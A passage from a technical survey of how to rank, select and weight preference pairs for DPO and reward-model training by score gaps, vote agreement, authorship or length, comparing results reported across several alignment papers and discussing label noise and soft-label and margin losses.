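Diwan and colleagues then trained models on only the pairs above a threshold and had GPT-4 grade the results on the MT-Bench benchmark:

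| Model | All pairs | Gap of at least 1 | Gap of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.96 | 6.97 (48% of pairs) | 6.99 (21%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.40 | 7.77 (57%) | 7.80 (31%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.74 | 7.88 (57%) | 7.85 (48%) |

Mistral did best at a threshold of 0.5, scoring 7.13 when trained on 70% of the pairs. This result was compared with training on the full dataset, not on random subsets of the same size, so some of the gain may come from training on less data. The thresholds also need checking before reuse. A gap of 2 means that the typical token in one response is about seven times as probable as in the other, which seems a large difference for nearly a third of the pairs.

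### Confidence from a small judge

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, call their method Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization. Their "weak LLM" is really a small Bradley–Terry reward model, with at most half a billion parameters, which they train on human labels. It then labels the remaining pairs itself, and each pair gets the weight

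weight = 2 · ( σ(score gap) − 0.5 )

This value runs from 0 for equal scores toward 1 for a very large gap. With the scores in the invented table, pair A would get 0.90 and pair B 0.10. Pair C would get 0.64, but its label would be reversed, because the small model always chooses the response it scores higher.

The scorers matched held-out human labels on 64.8% of pairs on average. DPO models of the same size, judged by their implicit rewards, matched 53.8%, or 54.9% if they first had a round of ordinary fine-tuning. The scorers also trained faster, in 2,450 seconds compared with 3,319 for DPO alone and 4,978 for DPO with fine-tuning. Someone who has labels but no scores therefore has good reason to train a small reward model instead of a small DPO model.

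Afzali and colleagues measured how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response above the response from the same model before preference training. By this measure, the method produced better models than ordinary DPO, even though a scorer with 65% accuracy reverses about a third of the labels. With the scorer trained on 30% of the human labels, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 70.6% over four datasets, compared with 65.1% for ordinary DPO on all the human labels. For a smaller OPT model, the figures were 68.8% and 66.4%, though the method did slightly worse than DPO on the combined HH data.

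These results come from single runs evaluated by a reward model, which may have the same biases as the scorer. The paper also calls the weight "well-calibrated" because it lies between 0 and 1, but it still needs a fitted temperature.

A prompted judge needs no training labels. Zhu and colleagues used the log-probability margin between "A" and "B", which takes only one generated token per pair, whereas one of the reasoning judges they compared generated about 900 on a standard benchmark. Running the judge in both orders doubles the computation but shows whether it simply picks whichever response comes first.

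### Votes, authors and lengths

Vote counts measure agreement directly but coarsely. With four annotators and no ties, a pair can only be split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, so a large dataset falls into three groups. Kaufmann and colleagues ranked MultiPref pairs by the agreement among their four annotators. A reward model trained with this ranking still scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2 than one trained on the choices alone. Using each annotator's stated strength of preference instead gave a gain of 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

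Some annotators are more careful than others, so a developer may want to weight their votes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates the true preference for each comparison from the votes, then estimates how often each annotator reports that preference correctly, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If their errors are independent, the odds are 9 to 2.25 in favor of B, which gives B an 80% probability of being the true preference even though A won the vote. The method assumes that each comparison has a true preference, so an annotator who consistently prefers short answers in a group that likes long ones would look unreliable.

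If the source recorded which model wrote each response, pairs can be ranked by model, since the better model's response is more likely to win. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) labels pairs this way without a judge, always choosing the response from the larger of two models in the same family. With Qwen models of 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, these labels agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked similar labels against known answers and found them right for 84.5% to 89.1% of pairs from agentic tasks, but only 66.3% to 66.8% of pairs from reasoning tasks. These figures cover less than a quarter of the pairs, because the known answers did not show which response was better in the rest.

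As a measure of certainty, authorship has an obvious limit. Every pair written by the same two models gets the same value, so it can rank groups of pairs but not the pairs within a group. The label also becomes easy to guess from style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that if two models use some feature at rates p and q, and write independently, that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

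1/2 + |p − q| / 2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, finds the larger model's answer 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this.

Length is one of these features, which makes it a poor fallback in a dataset with many authors. Curci and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B, with a median difference of 510 characters. For OLMo 2 7B and 1B, the larger model's response was longer in 48% of pairs, and the median difference was zero. If a developer merged the two datasets and ranked pairs by signed length difference, the Qwen pairs would dominate the top of the list because of which models wrote the responses.

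### When no ranking is safer

A proxy that works on one dataset can do harm on another. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways, and GPT-4 judged the results. One of their measures, IFD, reflects how much the prompt helps a model predict the response.

| Basis for selection | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, HH | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
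|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Largest reward-model gap | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| Largest implicit reward gap | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Largest IFD gap | 1.75% | 11.25% | 72.05% |

The implicit gap beat random selection on HH but lost to it by 16 points on the summaries. The two-point difference between the reward model and random selection on HH is within the noise of a 400-prompt test, but the large losses aren't. Nobody could have predicted them from the UltraFeedback results.

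Random order is safer than an untested fallback because it doesn't favour mislabelled pairs. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong and a developer keeps half the dataset. Random selection keeps about 1,000 wrong labels, or 20% of what remains. A fallback that ranks 60% of the wrong labels in the top half keeps 1,200, or 24%, while a good one might keep only 800. The developer can't know which kind they have without testing it. A length-based fallback also favours pairs with one long and one short answer, which changes what the dataset contains.

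If there is no need to discard data, equal weights are simpler still. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, which ranks pairs by strength within groups, does this by putting each pair with no strength signal in a group of its own. They prove that the loss for that pair is then the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the model learns which response won but not by how much.

### Mixing score gaps and token counts

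The worst results come from using a fallback for some pairs and sorting everything together. Take the six invented pairs and remove the scores of D and E. A program that uses the absolute score gap where it exists, and the absolute length difference where it doesn't, produces these values:

| Pair | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| D | 300 | Tokens |
| A | 2.9 | Score points |
| E | 2 | Tokens |
| C | 1.5 | Score points |
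| F | 1.1 | Score points |
| B | 0.2 | Score points |

Pair E's responses are nearly the same length, at 60 and 62 tokens, yet E outranks three scored pairs. Its annotators happened to be unanimous, but the program didn't have that information. If the program had measured length in characters, at roughly four per token, E's value would be about 8 and E would also outrank A. If it had kept the signs, E's value would be −2 and E would rank last, just below C.

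In a real dataset, most length differences are in the tens or hundreds and most score gaps are below ten. Nearly all the unscored pairs would therefore go to the top of the ranking. If a fifth of the pairs had no scores and a developer kept the top fifth, the reward model would have almost no influence on the selection.

The first of three reasonable repairs converts each value to a **percentile within its source**, so that each pair is ranked only against pairs measured the same way. Among the four scored pairs, ranking by signed gap gives A 87.5, F 62.5, B 37.5 and C 12.5. Among the two unscored pairs, D gets 75 and E gets 25. The units no longer matter, but the method assumes that the sources are equally certain, so that the middle pair of one deserves the same rank as the middle pair of the other. It also treats length as informative, so D ranks second overall only because one of its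 responses is long.

**A calibrated probability for each source** avoids both assumptions but needs more data. The temperature formula from earlier isn't quite enough, because it estimates who will win before anyone has seen the label. A useless fallback would then give 50% in every source, however reliable the labels were. To compare sources, one needs the chance that a second annotator would confirm the label:

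P(second annotator agrees) = σ( a + c · proxy )

A developer fits a and c separately for each source, using a sample of pairs that someone has judged again. The constant a measures how reliable the source's labels are overall, and c measures how much the proxy adds. If the proxy adds nothing, c is close to zero and every pair in the source gets the same probability.

If we treat the invented votes as the second judgments, the four scored pairs give a = 1.24 and c = 0.36. The probabilities are 91% for A, 84% for F, 79% for B and 67% for C. Two pairs are too few to fit a slope for length, so D and E both get their source's average of 80%. The estimate of c is about as large as its standard error, so a real fit would need far more than four pairs.

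The third repair keeps **separate rankings** and never compares a score with a token count. One list ranks the scored pairs A, F, B, C, and the other contains D and E. This assumes only that the proxy works within each source. Simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the separation matters. Their simulated annotators were in groups with different working speeds, and response time was the strength signal. Ranking within groups needed 61% to 83% of the data to match ordinary Bradley–Terry training, whereas pooling all the groups performed only slightly better than ordinary training.

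Separate lists don't tell a developer how many pairs to take from each. Taking the top half of both lists brings back the assumption behind percentiles, that the sources are equally certain. The three repairs give these orders:

| Method | Order, most to least certain |
|---|---|
| No repair | D, A, E, C, F, B |
| Percentiles | A, D, F, B, E, C |
| Calibrated probabilities | A, F, D and E tied, B, C |
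| Separate rankings | A, F, B, C; D and E in another list |

Calibration is the best choice when a developer can collect a few hundred second judgments per source. Otherwise, separate rankings are safer than percentiles because they require someone to choose the quotas openly.

Deng and colleagues convert gaps from different scorers to a range of 0 to 1 by setting a lower and an upper limit. They tune these limits because they have no reliable labels to fit. The rescaled gaps can be useful for combining several scores on the same pair, but rescaling doesn't calibrate them, so a value of 0.8 from one scorer needn't mean the same chance of a correct label as 0.8 from another.

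### When scores are missing for a reason

If a scoring job crashed halfway through a shuffled file, the unscored pairs resemble the scored ones, and leaving them out only makes the dataset smaller. More often, a whole dataset or language has no scores. Suppose a developer merges 8,000 scored English pairs with 2,000 unscored Swahili pairs. The value used in place of the missing score gaps then determines where the Swahili pairs rank, regardless of how sure the annotators were. If the developer uses zero and drops the fifth of pairs with the smallest absolute gaps, every Swahili pair disappears. If the developer uses the difference in token counts, the fifth ranked most certain is almost entirely Swahili.

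Percentiles would keep Swahili at a fifth of the selection, which may be what the developer wants. But if second annotators confirm 85% of the English labels and 65% of the Swahili ones, equal percentiles don't mean equal certainty. A calibration fitted only on English pairs wouldn't reveal this difference, so second annotators have to label some Swahili pairs too. A correct ranking by certainty will then put most Swahili pairs near the bottom, and the developer will have to decide whether the model needs Swahili data enough to set a quota for it.

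Some pairs may lack scores because their responses exceed the reward model's token limit. Using length difference as the fallback would then tend to rank those pairs highest. Comparing scored and unscored pairs by source, language, task and length before choosing a fallback catches most of these problems.

### What to publish with a ranking

Anyone who publishes a ranking, or a dataset selected with one, should include a short record like this one for the unrepaired example:

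| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scorer | Name and version of the reward model; absolute gap; whether it trained on these pairs |
| Coverage | 4 of 6 pairs (67%), with separate figures for each source and language |
| Fallback rule | Absolute length difference in tokens, not rescaled; name of the tokenizer |
| Share of selected pairs that the fallback ranked | 2 of the top 3 (67%) |

People are most likely to leave out the last entry. Here the fallback covers a third of the dataset but supplies two-thirds of the selection, so a reader can see that the ranking depends mostly on length. Ranking by percentile would have selected A, D and F, and the fallback would have supplied one-third of the selection.

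## What happens when training data are selected or weighted by the gap

To select part of a preference dataset for training, Deng and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest score gaps, because noise is unlikely to have reversed their labels, while Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the smallest gaps, because the model has more left to learn from them. Both groups trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models with DPO on their selected tenth of UltraFeedback, and both got better results than with a random tenth.

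A gain from training on large-gap pairs may not mean that annotators were surer of those labels, because training on small-gap pairs has also produced a gain.

### Keeping the largest gaps

Besides training their 3-billion-parameter Llama on the 2,000 pairs with the largest gaps, Deng and colleagues trained it on pairs from the middle and the bottom of each ranking. The gaps came from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and from the implicit rewards of a small DPO-trained Llama, and the near-zero pairs had gaps between −1 and 1. These are the win rates, with the earlier results for the largest gaps and for random pairs included for comparison:

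| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model gap: largest | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| Reward-model gap: near zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| Reward-model gap: most negative | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
| Implicit gap: largest | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Implicit gap: near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Implicit gap: most negative | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
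| Both gaps combined: largest | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Random 2,000 pairs | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| All pairs | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Training on pairs with large positive gaps gave better results than training on pairs with near-zero gaps in five of the six comparisons, the exception being the implicit gap on the Reddit summaries. Pairs with the most negative gaps gave the worst result every time. Because those gaps are also large in absolute size, selecting by absolute gap would have mixed the best pairs with the worst.

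The last two rows show why a random subset is a better baseline than the full dataset. On the summaries, training on 2,000 random pairs beat training on all 92,858 by almost ten points. A method that kept 2,000 pairs could therefore have beaten the full dataset even if it chose them no better than at random.

To combine the two gaps, Deng and colleagues treat each rescaled gap, which runs from 0 to 1, as the probability that the label is right and calculate

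P = p₁p₂ / ( p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) )

If one scorer gives a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.2, the combined probability is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69. A gap of −2 or lower becomes a probability of zero, which normally makes the combined probability zero too, so either scorer alone can exclude a pair. The formula assumes that the scorers' errors are independent, so if both overrate long answers, it counts the same mistake twice.

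Deng and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of the data. One was a base model with basic fine-tuning, the other Meta's finished Instruct model. They used the original UltraFeedback pairs and a version with new responses, in which a reward model had picked the best and worst of five answers from the Instruct model. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

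| Training pairs | Base, original | Instruct, original | Base, new responses | Instruct, new responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.96% | 24.59% | 9.51% | 31.92% |
| Largest reward-model gap | 14.81% | 25.24% | 18.63% | 34.80% |
| Largest implicit gap | 17.80% | 29.44% | 16.25% | 32.92% |
| Largest combined | 19.09% | 30.46% | 20.01% | 36.47% |
| All pairs | 15.30% | 26.54% | 16.45% | 32.44% |

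The combined selection scored about four points higher than the full data in each column, or 1.4 to 4.1 points higher after adjustment for length. Each scorer was less dependable alone. The reward model's selection did worse than the full data on the original pairs, and the implicit gap's selection did slightly worse with the base model on the new responses.

A real scorer makes mistakes, so these results can't separate the benefit of clear pairs from the benefit of avoiding misjudged ones. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a reward model's scores as the truth. They tested reward-model training, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Pairs with larger gaps consistently gave better results, especially with smaller base models, and the advantage remained when the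 reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) also favours easy pairs, defined as those with a low DPO loss when a model hasn't trained on them. The DPO loss is −log σ(implicit reward gap), so with a single scorer, sorting pairs from lowest to highest loss is the same as sorting them from largest to smallest signed implicit gap. Across four models and two datasets, dropping the difficult pairs improved the results, while the order of the remaining pairs made little difference. A developer who sorts pairs from easy to hard but still trains on all of them may therefore miss most of the benefit.

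### Keeping the smallest gaps

Qi and colleagues scored pairs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, and kept the 10% with the smallest implicit gaps. They trained a different model, Tulu 3 8B after fine-tuning but before preference training. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o. The "low-loss" column is their implementation of the method from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, which favours large gaps.

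| Dataset | Pairs | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | Low-loss 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 385,000 | 17.92% | 16.58% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 20.56% | 19.60% | 17.46% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.41% | 17.53% | 16.69% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.09% | 18.74% |

Selecting the pairs with the smallest gaps beat random selection by about one point on each dataset. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and no single row is convincing. The agreement across all four rows is better evidence. Low-loss selection never beat random selection, which is hard to reconcile with the gains other researchers report for it.

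Qi and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on the same subsets and tested them on the RewardBench benchmark. Models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps again scored higher than those trained on random pairs on every dataset, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, but models trained on the full data scored higher still on three of the four. With the Skywork pairs, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% for the full data to 61.4% for the smallest gaps. Random selection did almost as badly, at 63.4%, so most of that loss probably came from having less data.

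They argue for small gaps because a pair's influence on DPO training is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), which falls from 0.45 at a gap of 0.2 to 0.05 at a gap of 2.9.

This argument has two problems. A pair's influence depends on its gap in the model being trained, which starts at zero for every pair. Gaps from another model can only predict which pairs will keep their influence later.

The influence is also strongest at negative gaps, where the rejected response has the higher score, so the argument is also a reason to select those pairs. Qi and colleagues assume in their theory that gaps aren't negative, but they rank pairs by the signed gap, lowest first. If more than 10% of pairs have negative gaps, as is common with reward models, then every pair in the selected tenth has one. Their "difficult" pairs may therefore be mostly pairs whose scores conflict with the label, rather than pairs with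 nearly equal scores.

In their own results on SHP, a reward model trained on the lowest 5% of gaps scored 62.8% on RewardBench, compared with 70.6% for the lowest 10% and 71.1% for the lowest 15%. The drop at 5% fits the suspicion that the lowest gaps contain many wrong labels. Training on half as much data as the 10% subset may also have lowered the score, though 5% of SHP is still more than 19,000 pairs.

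Some of the method's advantage may also have come from preferring long responses. In the Skywork dataset, the chosen responses in the pairs it selected averaged 2,198 tokens, against 2,057 overall. Dividing each implicit reward by the response's length before selection lowered RewardBench accuracy from 75.9% to 74.2%.

### Training on small-gap pairs without the comparison

Small-gap pairs can be useful for something other than DPO. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that results with the ordinary DPO loss get worse as the rating difference gets smaller. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating difference and trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each.

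They attribute this to likelihood displacement, a side effect of DPO. The loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 and that of the rejected one by 20. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward gap rises from 0 to 1, as intended, but the model becomes less likely to write either response. Displacement can happen more easily when the two responses are similar.

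Pang and colleagues therefore train with DPO on the clear pairs first. For pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5, they switch to supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. The choice of threshold matters a great deal:

| Training method | Fine-tuned pairs | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
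| No preference training | – | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| Threshold 1 | 18,653 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| Threshold 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.80% | 2.61% |

At the highest threshold, half the dataset went to fine-tuning and the raw win rate dropped below the starting model's. Even the best setting did worse than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, scoring 16.6% against 20.4%. With Mistral 7B, the method beat DPO on AlpacaEval and about matched it on Arena-Hard.

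They also tried discarding the small-gap pairs after training on the clear ones. Compared with discarding them, fine-tuning on their chosen responses notably improved the length-adjusted win rate and left the raw win rate about the same. This shows that the chosen responses in small-gap pairs are worth imitating. It provides little evidence about whether the labels are correct, because fine-tuning doesn't compare the two responses in a pair. If both are good, the model can learn from either, so it hardly matters which one the annotator picked.

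### Why the studies disagree

The type of scorer can't be the whole explanation. Deng and colleagues tested external and implicit gaps on the same data, and on two of three datasets, training on pairs with large gaps worked better than training on pairs with near-zero gaps, whichever scorer was used. Qi and colleagues and *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* both rely on what DPO-trained models have learned, yet they recommend selecting pairs from opposite ends of the ranking.

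How a scorer was trained may matter more than its type. On UltraFeedback, training on the pairs with the most negative implicit gaps was disastrous in Deng and colleagues' experiment but slightly useful in Qi and colleagues'. Deng and colleagues' small scorer was trained on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset, so a large negative gap meant that a label conflicted with the labels on similar pairs. Qi and colleagues used a finished model, whose preferences may simply have differed from those behind the labels. Deng and colleagues also took a more extreme slice, about 3% of the dataset instead of 10%. Nobody has swapped the scorers to test these explanations.

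Researchers have done more to test the effect of model capacity. Wibisono and colleagues found that the advantage of easy pairs was greatest for small models, and *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* concludes that a model's capacity determines how much difficulty it can handle. Deng and colleagues' results for Qwen 2.5 are consistent with this. After adjustment for length, training on their selected tenth of the data beat training on all of it by 6.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter one.

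Prior training may matter as well as size. Deng and colleagues also tested a subset of pairs whose responses had nearly equal IFD, which measures how much a prompt helps a model predict the response. On the original UltraFeedback pairs, the base model did worse with this subset than with the pairs that had the largest reward-model gaps (11.4% against 14.8%), while the Instruct model did better (28.0% against 25.2%). A model that already handles the obvious cases may benefit more from subtle ones. Size alone can't explain the conflicting results, though, because Qi and colleagues got gains from small-gap pairs with a reward model of only 2 billion parameters.

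The amount of data could also matter. A tenth of SHP is 38,500 pairs, which could be difficult for many different reasons, whereas the 2,000 most extreme pairs of a dataset may mostly share one defect. Qi and colleagues varied the share they kept, but they did not include the comparison that would answer the question, a large-gap subset from the same scorer at each size.

These experiments also don't rule out an effect from the choice of judge. UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, and models from the same family judged the trained models in all the AlpacaEval results above. Selecting the pairs on which GPT-4's ratings differ most could therefore raise AlpacaEval scores because the rater and the judge share preferences. Deng and colleagues' gains on the new responses weaken this objection because other reward models supplied both the labels and the external gaps, although GPT-4 was still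 the judge.

### Label noise and what filtering removes

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, studied noise by adding it themselves. They trained T5 models with 770 million parameters, so the win rates are now mostly of historical interest, but the design is still instructive. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" reward model defined which response in each pair was better. The researchers then corrupted a known share of the labels in one of three ways:

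- Random noise reverses every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a temperature, so close pairs get more wrong labels.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each score before the higher one wins, much as an imperfect reward model would.

The harm from added noise depended on how much noise there already was. Below a noise rate of 30%, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At a given rate, the type of noise made little difference. Models trained with 45% wrong labels still beat the starting model more than half the time, but at 50% they no longer did. The researchers cite noise rates of 20% to 40% in real preference data, and the upper end of that range is close to where the win rate starts to fall steeply.

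Gao and colleagues then kept only the pairs for which the gold model's confidence, σ(gap), exceeded a threshold. This helped a lot against stochastic and Gaussian noise but not at all against random noise. The chance of a wrong label at two different gaps shows why. These figures use the settings that gave 20% noise overall on the Reddit summaries:

| Type of noise | Wrong labels at a gap of 0.2 | Wrong labels at a gap of 2.9 |
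|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% | 20% |
| Stochastic | 44% | 4% |
| Gaussian | 46% | 9% |

Removing pairs with small gaps lowers the noise rate only if errors are concentrated in those pairs. Errors follow this pattern when annotators misread close comparisons, but not when they click the wrong button, which is as likely at large gaps as at small ones.

A threshold of 0.8 consistently improved results for the first kind of error, even though it removed more than half the pairs. At 0.99, so little data remained that results got worse. Increasing DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model didn't help against noise. Raising the dropout rate, another common safeguard against overfitting, made results considerably worse.

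The filter must have ignored the direction of the label, because it failed against random noise even though the gold model defined which labels were wrong. With a signed gap, any threshold above 0.5 would have removed every wrong label. A real scorer couldn't do nearly as well, but it could catch some random errors by their negative gaps. The successful results also somewhat overstate how well the filter works, since the same gold scores determined where the errors fell and which pairs the filter removed.

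Noise also pulls the learned gaps toward zero, an effect that Deng and colleagues analyse. If a pair has a true gap of 2.9 and an error adds or subtracts 2 with equal chance, the label follows a probability of 99% half the time and 71% the other half. The average is 85%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.75.

Selecting pairs with large observed gaps has the opposite effect, because it favours pairs whose errors happened to be positive. This may partly cancel the shrinkage, which Deng and colleagues offer as a reason why selection helps. It also makes the selected pairs look clearer than they are, so anyone who later uses the trained model's implicit rewards to estimate certainty should fit a new temperature on pairs not selected by gap.

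### Putting the gap into the loss

A developer can keep every pair and let the gap change what the model learns from it. One way is to replace the label with a probability. Let q be the chance that a person would prefer the chosen response, and let g be the implicit reward gap in the model being trained. Putting q and g into the earlier formula for many votes on one pair gives the soft-label DPO loss:

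loss = −q · log σ(g) − (1 − q) · log σ(−g)

Its slope is again σ(g) − q, so training stops changing the gap when σ(g) = q. With q = 1 this is the ordinary DPO loss, whose slope is never zero, so widening the gap always reduces the loss.

Pairs A and B from the invented example have score gaps of 2.9 and 0.2, so at a temperature of 1 their values of q are 0.95 and 0.55. At the start of training g is zero, so the slopes are 0.50 − 0.95 = −0.45 for A and 0.50 − 0.55 = −0.05 for B. The ordinary loss gives both pairs a slope of −0.50, so soft labels leave A with nine-tenths of its usual influence and B with one-tenth.

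**A target margin** uses the score gap differently. It subtracts a required gap m inside the logistic function:

loss = −log σ(g − m)

The slope is −(1 − σ(g − m)). If m is the score gap, the slope at the start of training is −0.55 for B and −0.95 for A, both steeper than under the ordinary loss. A developer can also multiply the ordinary loss by the score gap, which changes each pair's influence but sets no target for the model's gap. The table compares these methods at the start of training and at the point where the model's gap reaches the scorer's.

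| Loss | B, start | A, start | B, when g = 0.2 | A, when g = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Soft label | −0.05 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Target margin | −0.55 | −0.95 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Multiplied by the gap | −0.10 | −1.45 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

Under the ordinary loss, the close pair keeps its influence, at 0.45 in Qi and colleagues' argument, while the clear pair's falls to 0.05. Soft labels reverse these values at the start of training. Which weighting is preferable depends on whether a small gap means that the model hasn't yet learned the preference or that there isn't really a preference, and the gap can't distinguish the two.

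Besides reducing a pair's weight, a soft label can push the model's gap back down. Suppose training on other data raises the model's gap for pair B to 1. The slope becomes 0.73 − 0.55 = +0.18, so training on B lowers the gap. If the scorer correctly rates B as nearly a tie, this prevents overconfidence. But if the scores don't reflect something every annotator noticed, as with pair E, the soft label limits how strongly the model learns a preference they all shared.

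The methods also treat a negative gap differently. Pair C has a score gap of −1.5 and a q of 0.18. Its soft-label slope at the start is 0.50 − 0.18 = +0.32, so the model learns to prefer the rejected response. With a target margin of −1.5, the slope is −0.18, so the model still learns the label, but more weakly. If the developer used the absolute gap as the margin, the slope would be −0.82, and the most suspicious label of the six would have more influence than under ordinary DPO. Multiplying the loss by a negative gap is worse still, because the loss then has no minimum.

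These effects depend on the constant β. At β = 0.1, the two log ratios must differ by 29 to reach the soft-label target for pair A. With ordinary DPO, a smaller β lets a pair influence training for longer. Deng and colleagues found that at β = 0.01, training on 3,000 selected pairs could match training on the full dataset of 60,000. But when they selected pairs with only one scorer, the same setting sometimes produced garbled text, and AlpacaEval win rates fell by more than 10 points.

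### Asking which preference is stronger

Target margins need a measure of strength, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking for a comparison instead. An annotator sees two preference pairs and says in which one the chosen response wins more clearly. The model's current gap on the weaker pair becomes the target margin for the stronger one:

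loss = −log σ( gap of the stronger pair − gap of the weaker pair )

Training treats the weaker pair's gap as a fixed number so that the model can't reduce the loss by reversing its preference on that pair. Chittepu and colleagues also limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model, because the loss could otherwise explode.

They tested the method on UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter Llama, using the dataset's ratings to decide which of two pairs had the stronger preference. In one version, every pair served equally often as the stronger one. In the other, they drew two pairs at random and trained on whichever was stronger. A pair stronger than 90% of the others then appears about nine times as often as one stronger than 10%. The table shows accuracy on held-out labels, the rank correlation between implicit gaps and rating differences, the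 win rate against ordinary DPO, and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate.

| Training method | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 0.30 | – | 11.7% |
| Same margin for all pairs | 71.2% | 0.30 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Rating difference as margin | 71.9% | 0.35 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Rating difference as weight | 72.1% | 0.35 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
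| Pair comparisons, equal use | 80.0% | 0.37 | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Pair comparisons, random draw | 71.1% | 0.37 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Using the pairs equally gave by far the best accuracy, but the random draw produced better text. Chittepu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which equal use helped the model classify more of the weak preferences correctly but lowered its accuracy on the strong ones. Every pair counts equally toward accuracy, and Pang and colleagues found that about half of UltraFeedback's pairs differ by less than 1.5 rating points, so gains on weak preferences can raise overall accuracy considerably. Some of those preferences are probably noise, and learning them doesn't help a model write better text.

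A developer who chose a version by its accuracy on held-out labels would have picked the wrong one for generating text. This result may not hold in every setting. The win rates against DPO were judged by UltraRM, a reward model from the UltraFeedback project, so its scores may reflect the same preferences as the ratings. The random draw also came first on AlpacaEval, which uses a different judge, though by a smaller margin.

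Chittepu and colleagues then replaced the ratings with comparisons by GPT-4.1-mini on a sample of 5,000 pairs. The random-draw version won 65% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the rating-difference margin won 58%. The random-draw version was 63% accurate on held-out labels, the same as ordinary DPO. The researchers haven't tested the method with human annotators, who would have to read four responses for each judgment.

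The rank correlations are all low. Even models trained with information about strength reached only 0.37, so their implicit gaps would be a poor substitute for the ratings when ranking individual pairs. The equal-use version had nearly the best rank correlation but the lowest ordinary correlation, 0.24 compared with 0.29 for DPO. Its gaps ordered the pairs slightly better but distorted how far apart they were, which would matter to anyone converting the gaps into probabilities.

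### Easy to learn and certain are different things

Large-gap pairs might train better models because annotators were sure of their labels, or because the pairs are easier to learn. Deng and colleagues' training curves support the second explanation. The loss fell quickly on pairs with the largest positive gaps and just as quickly on pairs with the most negative gaps, but it fell slowly and levelled off higher on pairs with gaps near zero. How fast a model learned a label therefore depended on the size of the score gap, even when learning that label made the model worse.

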